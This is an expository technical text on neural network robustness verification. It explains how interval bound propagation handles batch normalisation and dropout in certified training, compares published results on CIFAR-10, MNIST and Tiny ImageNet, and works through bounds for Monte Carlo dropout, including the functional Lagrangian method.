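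Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove but lowers its accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The comparison used CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, so each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The adversarially trained network classified 78.71% of unperturbed test images correctly, and 35.93% under a strong attack. However, a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. A network trained with IBP classified only 48.51% of unperturbed images correctly, but the verifier proved it robust and correct on 35.28%.

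### One training step

With batch normalisation, one step of IBP training on a batch of labelled images works as follows:

1. Run the unperturbed images through the network and compute μ and σ² for every normalisation layer.
2. Hold these values constant, so that each normalisation layer becomes the affine map y = ax + b.
3. Take the set of all images within the radius of each training image, and carry its intervals through the network with IBP.
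4. For each image, compute a lower bound mᵢ on the margin between the right class and each wrong class i.
5. Compute the loss log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), average it over the batch, and adjust the weights, γ and β to reduce it.

The loss in step 5 is the usual cross-entropy loss with each margin replaced by its lower bound. A smaller margin always gives a larger loss, so this loss is an upper bound on the loss for any permitted input under the same statistics. With a single wrong class, a margin bound of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, and a bound of −0.5 gives 0.97.

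Suppose four images give a neuron the values 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 1, so with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, the batch normalisation layer subtracts 2. If the perturbation can move each value by up to 0.5, the third image's interval is [2.5, 3.5] before the layer and [0.5, 1.5] after it. The first image's interval changes from [0.5, 1.5] to [−1.5, −0.5]. The following ReLU leaves the third image's interval unchanged and reduces the first image's interval to 0.

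The statistics are constant with respect to the perturbation, but they depend on the weights and the batch, so the next training step computes new ones.

Certified training usually begins with a radius of zero, which is close to ordinary training, and increases the radius to its target during a warmup phase.

### What the training bounds cover

These bounds are sound for a network that applies the clean batch's statistics to every permitted input, but not for one that recomputes the statistics from the perturbed batch. For example, if the four values above move to 1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, the mean becomes 1.75 and the variance 0.6875. The first image's normalised value is then about −0.30, which is outside its interval of [−1.5, −0.5].

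The bounds do not cover the finished network either, because it uses stored statistics. If the stored mean is 2.6 and the stored variance is 1, the third image's interval becomes [−0.1, 0.9], which includes zero, although the interval was entirely positive in training. The last update also changes the weights after the last bounds are computed, and the bounds cover only training images.

The guarantee therefore has to come from a separate verification after training, with the weights and statistics fixed. Mao and colleagues follow Wu and Johnson's advice and recompute the statistics over the training data instead of relying on a moving average. This takes little compute because it needs only ordinary forward passes on unperturbed images. They then verify the network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier.

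This final check does not depend on the training loss, so a network can have a valid proof even if the loss is not a true upper bound, provided that the verifier is sound. Two of the leading methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, use losses that are not true upper bounds. SABR first attacks the image to find a harmful input, then propagates a smaller box around that input instead of the whole permitted set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss. Mao and colleagues note that such losses have proved more effective than sound ones.

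### Why IBP makes neurons inactive

Some networks in early certified training had no batch normalisation layers, and others had them only after the convolutions. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed adding batch normalisation after every layer except the last, because they found that IBP training made too many neurons inactive.

A neuron is inactive for an image if its upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less, so it outputs 0 for every permitted change to the image. For three intervals of width 2, the ReLU turns [−3, −1] into the single value 0, turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1], and leaves [1, 3] unchanged, so the widths become 0, 1 and 2. Since IBP adds up these widths in the next layer, training can tighten the final bounds just by pushing neurons' values before the ReLU below zero.

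This lowers the loss but also reduces accuracy. An inactive neuron gives later layers no information about the image. It also passes back no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, so it may stay inactive.

Subtracting the batch mean makes it harder for training to make a neuron inactive. If training lowers the preceding layer's bias, the batch mean falls by the same amount and the normalised values do not change. While β is 0, the normalised values average to zero across the batch, so some must be positive unless they are all equal. Training can still lower the neuron's values by making β negative, which may be why normalisation reduces the number of inactive neurons without eliminating them.

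Shi and colleagues tested the two parts of normalisation separately on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The table gives averages over repeated runs. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test images the network misclassifies, and verified error is 100% minus verified accuracy.

| Subtract the mean | Divide by the standard deviation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
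|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.37% | 90.57% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.48% | 84.73% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| No | Yes | 16.94% | 80.40% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.30% | 75.90% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Each part helped, and together they almost tripled the share of active neurons. It is less obvious why dividing by the standard deviation helps, since dividing by a positive number cannot change a value's sign. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes the network easier to train in general, so training relies less on switching neurons off.

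Other results suggest that inactive neurons are only part of the explanation. The CROWN-IBP method uses tighter linear bounds during warmup. These bounds are exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones, so there is less to gain from switching neurons off. Normalisation still reduced verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%, and from 76.11% to 68.8% in a faster version.

Results from later methods also weaken the case for linking inactive neurons to poor accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that unperturbed images activated fewer neurons in networks trained with MTL-IBP or TAPS than in those trained with IBP. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Yet both methods gave higher natural accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and higher verified accuracy than IBP.

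### The 65.03% result

Shi and colleagues combined full normalisation with a new weight initialisation and two penalties during warmup. The first penalty was for bounds that widen too much from layer to layer, and the second was for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

Their best run on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 had a verified error of 65.03%, and the average over five runs was 65.58%. The best earlier result they list for this kind of network was 66.62%, after 2,000 passes through the training data. Their training took 160 passes and about 9,500 seconds on one GPU, roughly a twentieth of the earlier computation.

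A second experiment shows how much normalisation contributed:

| Training with 160 passes | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Normalisation after convolutions only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Normalisation after the hidden fully connected layer too | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initial weights and penalties | 51.72% | 65.58% |

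Full normalisation lowered verified error by 2.42 percentage points, and the other changes lowered it by another 1.43. Most of the benefit came from the one hidden fully connected layer that earlier networks had left unnormalised. With a shorter schedule of 70 passes, normalising only the convolutions raised verified error from 70.18% (no normalisation) to 71.12%.

The other changes seem to depend on normalisation. In the first table, the run without either part of normalisation appears to include the new initial weights and penalties, but its verified error of 69.91% is no better than plain IBP's. Shi and colleagues explain that, without normalisation, training can satisfy the penalty on wide bounds just by shrinking the network's outputs.

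### When normalisation widens the bounds

Normalisation also works against one of the other changes. At the start of training, a layer with n inputs and random weights w multiplies the average interval width by about

(n/2) × (average of |w|),

where the factor of a half comes from the ReLU. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing the first weights, this equals √n/4. For the largest layer in the experiments, which has 32,768 inputs, it is about 45. The new method draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

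Such small weights also shrink the values. If σ falls below 1 and γ is 1, normalisation widens the intervals. Shi and colleagues call the bounds looser in this case, although the true range widens by the same factor.

Under the paper's variance formula, if a layer's inputs come from normalised values with variance 1, its outputs start with a variance of about π/n. For n = 576, the standard deviation is about 0.074, so normalisation multiplies the widths by about 13.5. The paper lists the same growth for Kaiming initialisation, another standard method, without normalisation.

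Normalisation cancels the scale of the initial weights, as it cancels any rescaling of a layer once the statistics are recomputed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken their method, but they still measured a benefit. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), the logarithm of the growth in interval width from the input to the last layer was 16.29 with the old initial weights and 11.56 with the new ones. By the last epoch they list, the figures were 11.90 and 11.24.

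The scale cancels at the start, so the benefit probably arises during training, perhaps because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more. In a fully normalised network, the new initial weights lowered average verified error from 66.34% to 65.58% when used with the penalties, but raised it from 67.01% to 67.63% without them.

### Clean inputs, adversarial inputs or both

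*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the conventions that different methods use. By its account, SABR and the method of Shi and colleagues take the statistics only from unperturbed inputs. MTL-IBP takes the statistics for the IBP bounds from adversarial examples, and at evaluation it uses statistics from both clean and perturbed inputs. Mao and colleagues take the statistics from clean inputs for both the attack and the training bounds, and from the whole training population at test time. The papers by Shi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues describe their own conventions in the same way.

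The choice changes the bounds. Suppose an attack raises all four values in the earlier example by 0.5, to 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The third image's interval before normalisation is still [2.5, 3.5], but the three conventions give different results:

| Source of the statistics | Mean | Variance | Third image's interval after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 2 | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Adversarial inputs | 2.5 | 1 | [0, 1] |
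| Both together | 2.25 | 1.0625 | [0.24, 1.21] |

Each interval is exact for a layer with those fixed statistics, so the conventions are equally sound. They differ in how closely the network used to compute the training loss resembles the one that engineers will verify and use.

Clean statistics have the advantage of matching stored statistics that come from ordinary images. Adversarial statistics may suit a loss computed mainly on attacked inputs, since Awais and colleagues found that attacks shift the values inside a network away from its clean statistics. If the stored statistics come from both kinds of input, a verifier can still treat them as constants, but the engineer must deploy the network with the same mixed statistics.

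Kaulen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any convention gives decisively better results. Their experiments cannot settle this, because they use the MTL-IBP convention for both SABR and MTL-IBP, and clean statistics for IBP and CROWN-IBP. A difference between SABR and IBP could therefore come from either the method or the statistics.

They retrained SABR with its published settings in their own software, which uses adversarial batch statistics, whereas they say the original uses clean ones. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.66% compared with the published 79.24% at radius 2/255, and 51.67% compared with 52.38% at radius 8/255. This weakly suggests that the choice of statistics does not have a large effect on natural accuracy, although other differences between the two programs could have hidden one. The verified accuracies are not comparable, because the published figures come from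 a stronger kind of verifier.

A direct test would train the same method with each convention, keeping everything else the same, and verify the resulting networks with fixed statistics. None of the three papers reports such a test.

### Two faults in earlier code

A method's code may not follow its convention consistently, even when the convention is clear. Mao and colleagues found two faults in existing implementations, which they say most researchers would not have noticed without reading the code closely.

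The first occurs with gradient accumulation, which engineers use when a batch does not fit in memory. They split the batch into sub-batches, process them one at a time, add up the gradients and update the weights once. This gives the same result as processing the whole batch for most layers, but not for batch normalisation, because the faulty code normalises each sub-batch with its own statistics.

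Suppose the example batch of 1, 1, 3 and 3 is split so that the first sub-batch contains the two 1s and the second contains the two 3s. The sub-batch means are 1 and 3, so all four normalised values are 0, and the layer's output no longer distinguishes the images. With the full batch's statistics, the values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Real sub-batches are rarely this extreme, but smaller sub-batches give noisier statistics.

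Computing the statistics from the full batch and using them for every sub-batch fixes this. It requires an extra ordinary forward pass, which usually takes much less computation than a full update in certified training.

The second fault is that the statistics change within a single step. Many methods combine a natural loss, computed on unperturbed images, with a robust loss:

loss = (1 − w) × natural loss + w × robust loss + penalties.

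In the faulty code, the attack and the robust loss use the moving averages, while the natural loss uses the current batch's statistics. If the moving average of the mean is 2.6 and both variances are 1, the third image's clean value of 3 becomes 0.4 in the robust loss and 1 in the natural loss. The two losses are then computed on different networks, which Mao and colleagues say prevents training with w between 0 and 1.

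They fix this by using the clean batch's statistics for the attack, the bounds and both losses. This sets the statistics once per step, as in ordinary training, and makes w tunable. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the best value of w they found was 0.7 for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, and 1 for IBP and CROWN-IBP. They report that values other than 1 can improve both natural and verified accuracy by a large margin when the radius is small.

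### How much the repairs contribute

Mao and colleagues improved on the published verified accuracy in most settings, and say that this proves the importance of setting the statistics properly. In their appendix, however, they explain that they cannot separate the effect of the repairs from that of tuning, because the repairs also add new settings to tune.

They give the example of IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, where the published verified accuracy is 93.1%. Their code gives 93.18% with the same settings and 93.8% after further tuning. At face value, the new code accounts for 0.08 percentage points and tuning for 0.62. However, the published figure is the best of three runs, while theirs comes from a single run with a fixed random seed, so the new code may help slightly more than this suggests. Changing only the strength of the penalty on large weights moved the result between 93.56% and 93.82%,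 a larger difference than the 0.08 points from the new code.

They also trained a smaller network with the same settings in both their code and the leading earlier code, and report that theirs did better throughout. This is better evidence for the implementation, but they had tuned the settings in their own code, which may have favoured it.

Kaulen and colleagues show how much tuning alone may achieve. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark and kept the settings for which neither natural nor verified accuracy could rise without the other falling. The table compares some of their results with those in the original publications and CTBENCH. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by verified accuracy, and the last column uses the settings that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with CTBENCH.

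| Data and radius | Method | Original publication | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
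| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

The IBP figures under "Original publication" come from Shi and colleagues. At radius 8/255, their 2021 verified accuracy of 34.97% is within half a percentage point of the best result in the table. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. Later work has mainly improved natural accuracy at this radius.

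The gains are larger at small radii, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. SABR's verified accuracy there rose from 20.96% in CTBENCH to 27.42%, and its natural accuracy by more than 11 points. Kaulen and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to tuning. When they retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with published settings, their software gave similar results to the original code. Their batch size and final verifier also differ from those of Mao and colleagues, so the table does not isolate the effect of tuning either.

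Both groups chose their settings using the same images on which they reported accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a separate part of the CIFAR-10 training data, the results were worse in nearly every case. The proof for each verified image is still valid, but the share of new images that such a network could handle is probably lower than the share in the table.

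## Dropout switched off, fixed, or allowed to take any mask

For a dropout layer, the function to bound depends on whether the layer applies no mask, applies one known mask, or can apply any of the 2ⁿ possible masks on n neurons.

The same small example works for all of these cases. Two neurons, z₁ and z₂, can each independently take any value in [1, 2]. They pass through dropout with p = 0.5, and the network outputs z₁ − z₂.

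### Dropout switched off

Under today's convention, the layer is the identity, so a verifier can delete it. The output z₁ − z₂ then lies in [−1, 1]. Under the original convention, the layer multiplies each value by 1 − p, so the range is [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool can merge this factor into the weights of the next layer. Zero padding does not affect this merge because the dropout layer adds no shift.

DNNV removes several operations that do nothing. Shriver and colleagues name explicit identity operations, concatenations of a single input and the flattening of data that is already flat, but they do not mention dropout, so it is safer to remove the dropout layer before giving DNNV the file.

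Some variants of dropout do not become the identity when training ends. Labach and colleagues describe Standout, in which a second set of weights determines each neuron's probability of being kept. At inference, Standout multiplies each neuron's value by that probability. Both the value and the probability depend on the input, so the layer is not affine. Dropconnect drops individual weights instead of neurons, and its original version still samples from a normal distribution at inference. A normal distribution is unbounded, so in general no finite bound covers every output.

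### One known mask

A known mask turns the layer into y = Dx, where D is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each dropped neuron and 1/(1 − p) for each kept one. This map is affine, so zonotopes and star sets pass through it exactly. In the example, kept neurons double:

| z₁ | z₂ | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2z₁ − 2z₂ | [−2, 2] |
| Kept | Dropped | 2z₁ | [2, 4] |
| Dropped | Kept | −2z₂ | [−4, −2] |
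| Dropped | Dropped | 0 | 0 |

An interval verifier must apply the same mask to the lower and upper bounds. This is easy to get wrong because PyTorch's dropout layer draws a new mask every time the program calls it. If a program calls the layer once for the lower bounds and again for the upper bounds, it may keep the lower bound of z₁ and drop the upper one. The resulting interval runs from 2 to 0 and contains no values. With p = 0.5, this happens to each neuron a quarter of the time, so in a layer of ten neurons with positive bounds, at least one interval is reversed in about 94% of passes. The program should draw the mask once, store it and multiply both bounds by it.

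### Any mask, with intervals

Now suppose the mask is unknown and the neuron's value x lies in [l, u]. If the mask drops the neuron, the output is 0. If it keeps the neuron, the output lies between l/(1 − p) and u/(1 − p). The smallest interval that contains both cases is

[min(0, l/(1 − p)), max(0, u/(1 − p))].

This gives [0, 4] for both z₁ and z₂. Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−4, 4], which is also the exact range, since the four rows of the table together cover it. This range is four times as wide as the one with dropout off.

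The interval stays wide even when the input cannot vary. If a neuron is fixed at 1.5, its output after dropout has the interval [0, 3], because the mask alone can switch it between those two values. Shrinking the perturbation therefore cannot make these bounds arbitrarily tight.

Applying the rule correctly depends on what the stored probability means, which differs between libraries. PyTorch's `p` is the chance of dropping a neuron, while `prob` in BrainPy, another Python library, is the chance of keeping one, and the code divides by it. For a neuron in [1, 2] and a stored value of 0.2, the correct interval is [0, 2.5] in PyTorch and [0, 10] in BrainPy. A tool that treated the BrainPy value as a drop probability would compute [0, 2.5], which is unsound.

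### Any mask, with zonotopes

The interval rule discards the relation between the layer's input and its output. A zonotope can keep part of it by treating the mask as another unknown. Let s = 1/(1 − p), and write the neuron's mask entry as m = (1 + t)/2. Then t = −1 drops the neuron and t = 1 keeps it, and the zonotope allows everything in between as well. If x has centre c and radius r, so that it lies in [c − r, c + r], the output is

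y = smx = (s/2)(x + ct + t(x − c)).

The last term multiplies two unknowns, which a zonotope cannot represent. Its size is at most r, so the verifier can replace it with rw, where w is a new unknown between −1 and 1:

y = (s/2)(x + ct + rw).

For z₁ = 1.5 + 0.5e₁, this gives y₁ = 1.5 + 0.5e₁ + 1.5t + 0.5w. Its range is [−1, 4], whereas the interval rule gives the correct range, [0, 4]. The value −1 occurs only when e₁, t and w all equal −1. But w stands for the product of e₁ and t, so when both are −1, w should be 1 and y₁ should be 0. The zonotope allows w = −1 here because it treats w as independent of e₁ and t. In the full example, this widens the output range from [−4, 4] to [−5, 5].

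The zonotope does better when the neurons are related. Suppose z₂ = 3 − z₁, and the network adds the two outputs instead of subtracting them. The sum is largest when the mask keeps both neurons, at 2 × 3 = 6, so the true range is [0, 6]. Intervals give [0, 8]. In the zonotope the e₁ terms cancel, which leaves [−1, 7]. A verifier can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end, which gives [0, 7].

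Keeping t separate from w also helps when several neurons share a mask entry. Labach and colleagues describe spatial dropout for convolutional networks, where the mask drops whole channels instead of single pixels. If z₁ and z₂ are pixels of the same channel, the mask keeps or drops them together, so their difference lies in [−2, 2]. The zonotope gives exactly this range because the two 1.5t terms cancel, while intervals still give [−4, 4]. If every neuron has its own mask entry, there is nothing to cancel, and the verifier can merge t and w into one unknown without widening the bounds.

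### Linear bounds and the gap near zero

Dropout often follows a ReLU, so its inputs are never negative. In that case

0 ≤ y ≤ sx

holds for every mask, and a verifier that uses linear bounds or star sets can apply these two inequalities directly. They give [0, 4] for a single neuron and the exact range [0, 6] for the sum of the related neurons. If x can be negative as well as positive, two sloping lines do the same job:

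sl(u − x)/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ su(x − l)/(u − l).

All of these rules still include outputs that no mask produces. For a neuron in [1, 2], the real outputs are 0 and everything from 2 to 4, but the bounds also allow the values between 0 and 2. Whether this matters depends on the later layers. Suppose a neuron is fixed at 2, so its output is 0 or 4, and the rest of the network computes

ReLU(y) − 2 ReLU(y − 2).

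The result is 0 for both masks. But at y = 2 the formula gives 2, so no verifier that allows all of [0, 4] can prove an upper bound below 2. A verifier could split the problem into a dropped case and a kept case for each neuron, as exact methods do for ReLU, but a layer of 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ masks.

Checking every mask separately also leaves out the network with dropout off. In this example, turning dropout off gives y = 2 and an output of 2, although both masks give an output of 0. The interval, zonotope and linear rules do cover this case because they allow m to take fractional values, and m = 1 − p gives y = x.

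### What a guarantee over all masks is worth

A property proved for every mask holds on every random pass, however the program draws its random numbers, and would hold even if an attacker chose the mask. If the property is a positive margin between two classes, it also holds for the average over several passes, since an average of positive margins is positive. With s = 1 in place of 1/(1 − p), the same rules describe a network in which any set of neurons might fail and output zero.

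However, a very rare mask counts as much as a common one in this guarantee. Suppose 20 neurons each have the value 1, class 1's score is their sum after dropout with p = 0.5, and class 2's score is always 1. Each surviving neuron adds 2 to class 1's score, so class 1 wins unless the mask drops all 20. This happens about once in a million passes, but it still makes the property false.

For a classifier, this one mask usually limits robustness over all masks to images of at most one class, however tight the bounds are. If dropout applies to a whole layer and no connection bypasses it, dropping every neuron cuts the output off from the input, so the network gives the same answer for every image.

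A verifier could limit the masks instead, for example by requiring that at least k neurons survive. This is the linear constraint m₁ + … + mₙ ≥ k, which can be added to a star set or a linear program. In the example with 20 neurons, at least five survive in 99.4% of passes, and class 1 then scores at least 10. A property proved under this constraint would hold for the whole input set with at least that probability, provided the program draws the mask entries independently.

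*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses dropout for a different purpose, to find many models that perform about equally well. Assuming that the weights are bounded, it bounds the probability that a network's outputs before and after dropout differ by less than a chosen amount. The bound allows for unlikely masks that change the outputs more, but the difference is a mean square over a finite list of inputs. The output for one input could change a lot while the mean stays small, and the bound does not cover the infinitely many inputs around each listed one.

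### Training on bounds with dropout on

Dropout is a training method, so it can also appear in certified training. The clearest case is in the documentation of auto_LiRPA, a library that computes interval and linear bounds. Its *Examples* page includes a command that trains an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, to classify sentiment. The command sets dropout to 0.5 and uses a loss based on bounds over word substitutions. The command that verifies the trained network does not set dropout. A second page, *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, describes an LSTM that is trained in the ordinary way with the same dropout setting and then verified with interval or linear bounds.

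The examples do not explain how the training bounds treat the mask. Bounds over all masks would make a poor training loss. If dropout can cut the output off from the input, the worst case for each image is at least as bad as a constant prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average cross-entropy loss could then not fall below log 10, or about 2.3, the loss from giving every class the same probability.

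Drawing one mask per pass and using it for both bounds avoids this. It also leaves the average width of the intervals at the dropout layer unchanged. With p = 0.5, each width is equally likely to double or become zero.

These training bounds cover only the network with that mask. In the z₁ − z₂ example, a mask that keeps only z₁ gives the range [2, 4], which does not overlap the finished network's range of [−1, 1]. As with batch statistics, a guarantee requires a separate verification after training, with dropout off if that is how the engineer will use the network.

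It is unclear whether dropout makes a network easier or harder to certify. The auto_LiRPA examples do not compare certified training with and without dropout, and the networks that Koller and colleagues trained on zonotope bounds use batch normalisation but not dropout.

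## Monte Carlo dropout: bounding an average over random masks

A bound that holds for every mask is often far too loose for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several random passes. A tighter bound has to account for the probabilities of the masks.

### Why some systems keep dropout on

A classifier can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. Monte Carlo dropout gives a rough warning of this. As Labach and colleagues describe it, the program runs the network T times on the same input and draws a new mask each time. *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (2023) applies this to medical images, using the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their variance as the estimate of uncertainty. The variance is high when different masks give very different outputs.

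The method needs no change to training, but *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, estimates that running a network with sampling takes 20 to 100 times as much computation as running it without.

Monte Carlo dropout is based on the theory of Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Dropping a neuron has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so a network with dropout on has random weights. Researchers use the distribution of these weights to approximate the one that Bayesian statistics would give, which takes more computation to find.

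The approximation can be poor. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden neurons, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. On a line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If it is low on two separate clusters of training data, it must also be low in the space between them, where there is no data. Deeper networks can in principle avoid this, but in the paper's experiments similar problems sometimes remained after training. A proof that the variance is low on some input set therefore does not show that low uncertainty is justified there.

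### The expected output, the unsafe probability and the sampled average

A guarantee about Monte Carlo dropout can cover any of these:

- The expected output is the average over all masks, weighted by their probabilities. It depends only on the input.
- The unsafe probability is the chance that a single random pass gives an output in the unsafe set.
- The sampled average is the mean of the T passes that the program actually runs. It is random unless the program reuses the same masks.

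Take the two neurons from before, with z₁ and z₂ each in [1, 2] and p = 0.5, but let the network output ReLU(z₁ − z₂). With dropout off, the output lies in [0, 1]. With dropout on, there are four equally likely masks:

| Neurons kept | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 ReLU(z₁ − z₂) | [0, 2] |
| Only z₁ | 2z₁ | [2, 4] |
| Only z₂ | ReLU(−2z₂) = 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The expected output is a quarter of the sum of the four outputs,

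0.5 ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + 0.5z₁.

The expected output is smallest when z₁ = 1, where the ReLU term is zero and the output is 0.5. It is largest at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, where it is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. It therefore lies in [0.5, 1.5].

Verifying the network with dropout off does not show whether a bound holds for the expected output. The expected output can exceed 1, even though the output never does with dropout off. The expected output is also always at least 0.5, a bound that fails with dropout off.

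The expected output over random masks equals the output with dropout off if every layer after the dropout layer is affine, because applying an affine function and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. An ordinary verifier can then bound the expected output by analysing the network with dropout off. This rarely helps with classifiers, because they usually average class probabilities, which come from a non-affine function called softmax that turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

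A bound on the expected output gives only a loose bound on the unsafe probability. Suppose outputs above 3 are unsafe. Only the mask that keeps just z₁ can produce an unsafe output, so the unsafe probability is 0.25 when z₁ is above 1.5 and zero otherwise. Because the output is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and the bound of 1.5 on the expected output gives an unsafe probability of at most 1.5/3 = 0.5.

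The sampled average can also differ from the expected output. At z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, ten passes average 4 if every mask keeps only z₁, which happens about once in a million times. More likely errors matter too. Suppose a verifier proves that the expected probability of the right class exceeds that of one wrong class by at least 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values strays from its mean, the chance that the wrong class has the higher average over T passes is at most exp(−0.02T). This bound is 37% for 50 passes and less than 0.005% for 500. It applies to an input chosen before the program draws the masks. An attacker who knows the masks could look for an input on which they give the wrong class the higher average.

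### The functional Lagrangian

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that soundly bounds the expected output without listing the masks. Any layer can be random, so each input produces a distribution of outputs. The property to prove is that some quantity computed from this distribution, such as the expected probability of a class minus a limit of 0.7, is at most zero for every permitted input.

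The method adapts Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique that breaks a difficult problem into separate parts and adds penalty terms to account for the links between them. Suppose an input x leads to hidden values u and then to scores v, with randomness at either step, and we want an upper bound on the expected value of c(v). Choose any two functions λ₁ and λ₂. Adding and subtracting them changes nothing:

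E[c(v)] = E[λ₁(u)] + E[λ₂(v) − λ₁(u)] + E[c(v) − λ₂(v)].

The method then replaces each term on the right with its largest possible value:

1. the largest expected value of λ₁(u) over all permitted inputs x;
2. the largest value of E[λ₂(v)] − λ₁(u) over all u in their known range, where the expectation covers the randomness between u and v;
3. the largest value of c(v) − λ₂(v) over all v in their known range.

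The sum of these three numbers is a sound upper bound for any choice of λ₁ and λ₂. It may be loose, because the three maxima may occur at values of u and v that never occur together. Each extra layer in the network adds one term like the second. Berrada and colleagues call this method the functional Lagrangian because it allows λ to be any function, whereas ordinary Lagrangian methods use linear functions.

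In the example, let y = 2m₁z₁ − 2m₂z₂ be the value just before the ReLU, where m₁ and m₂ are the mask entries. Over all inputs and masks, y lies in [−4, 4], and its expected value over the masks is z₁ − z₂. With λ(y) = 0.5y, the largest value of ReLU(y) − λ(y) is 2, at either end of the range. The largest expected value of λ(y) is 0.5, at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, so the bound is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. No linear function gives a tighter bound here. The true maximum is 1.5, and taking the worst case over all masks gives a bound of 4.

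A quadratic function gives a tighter bound because it also uses the spread of y. With λ(y) = 0.5y + 0.1y², the largest value of ReLU(y) − λ(y) falls to 0.625, at y = ±2.5. The expected value of y² is (z₁ − z₂)² + z₁² + z₂², so the largest expected value of λ(y) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.1. The bound is now 0.625 + 1.1 = 1.725.

Setting λ(y) = ReLU(y) gives exactly 1.5, since ReLU(y) − λ(y) is then always zero. This is an example of the paper's Theorem 1, which guarantees that some choice of functions makes the bound on an expected value exact. But finding the largest expected value of that λ is the original problem, so in practice a verifier has to use simpler functions.

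The same method can bound the probability of an unsafe output by setting c to 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones. In the example, if outputs above 3 are unsafe, the best linear function gives an upper bound of 5/7, or about 0.71, while the true maximum is 0.25.

### How the method computes the dropout layer's expectation

With a linear λ, the verifier needs only the mean of the random layer. If a dropout layer feeds an affine layer with bias b, and W is the affine layer's weight matrix with the random mask applied, the expected output is E[W]x + b. Under today's scaling convention, E[W] is the weight matrix with dropout off. Each intermediate maximum then splits into separate problems for individual neurons. For ReLU, each problem requires checking only l, 0 and u, as in an ordinary network. The drop probability affects the bound only through the ranges of the values after dropout,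 which must hold for every mask.

With a quadratic λ, the expected value also depends on the variance, to which a neuron with value x and outgoing weight w contributes w²x²p/(1 − p). With an exponential λ, the expected value is a product with one factor per neuron, each a weighted average of the dropped and kept cases.

Anyone implementing these cases should derive the formulas again. The paper describes p_dropout as the probability of dropout but uses it as the probability of keeping a weight. Its variance term appears to omit the squares on the weight and the neuron's value. It also treats each weight as dropped independently, whereas ordinary dropout removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights together. The variance and independence problems do not affect the paper's dropout experiments, which use only linear functions and therefore only the mean.

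The last step, which involves the softmax, is not separable. Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly by considering each class score at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. For ten classes this gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a program can check in parallel.

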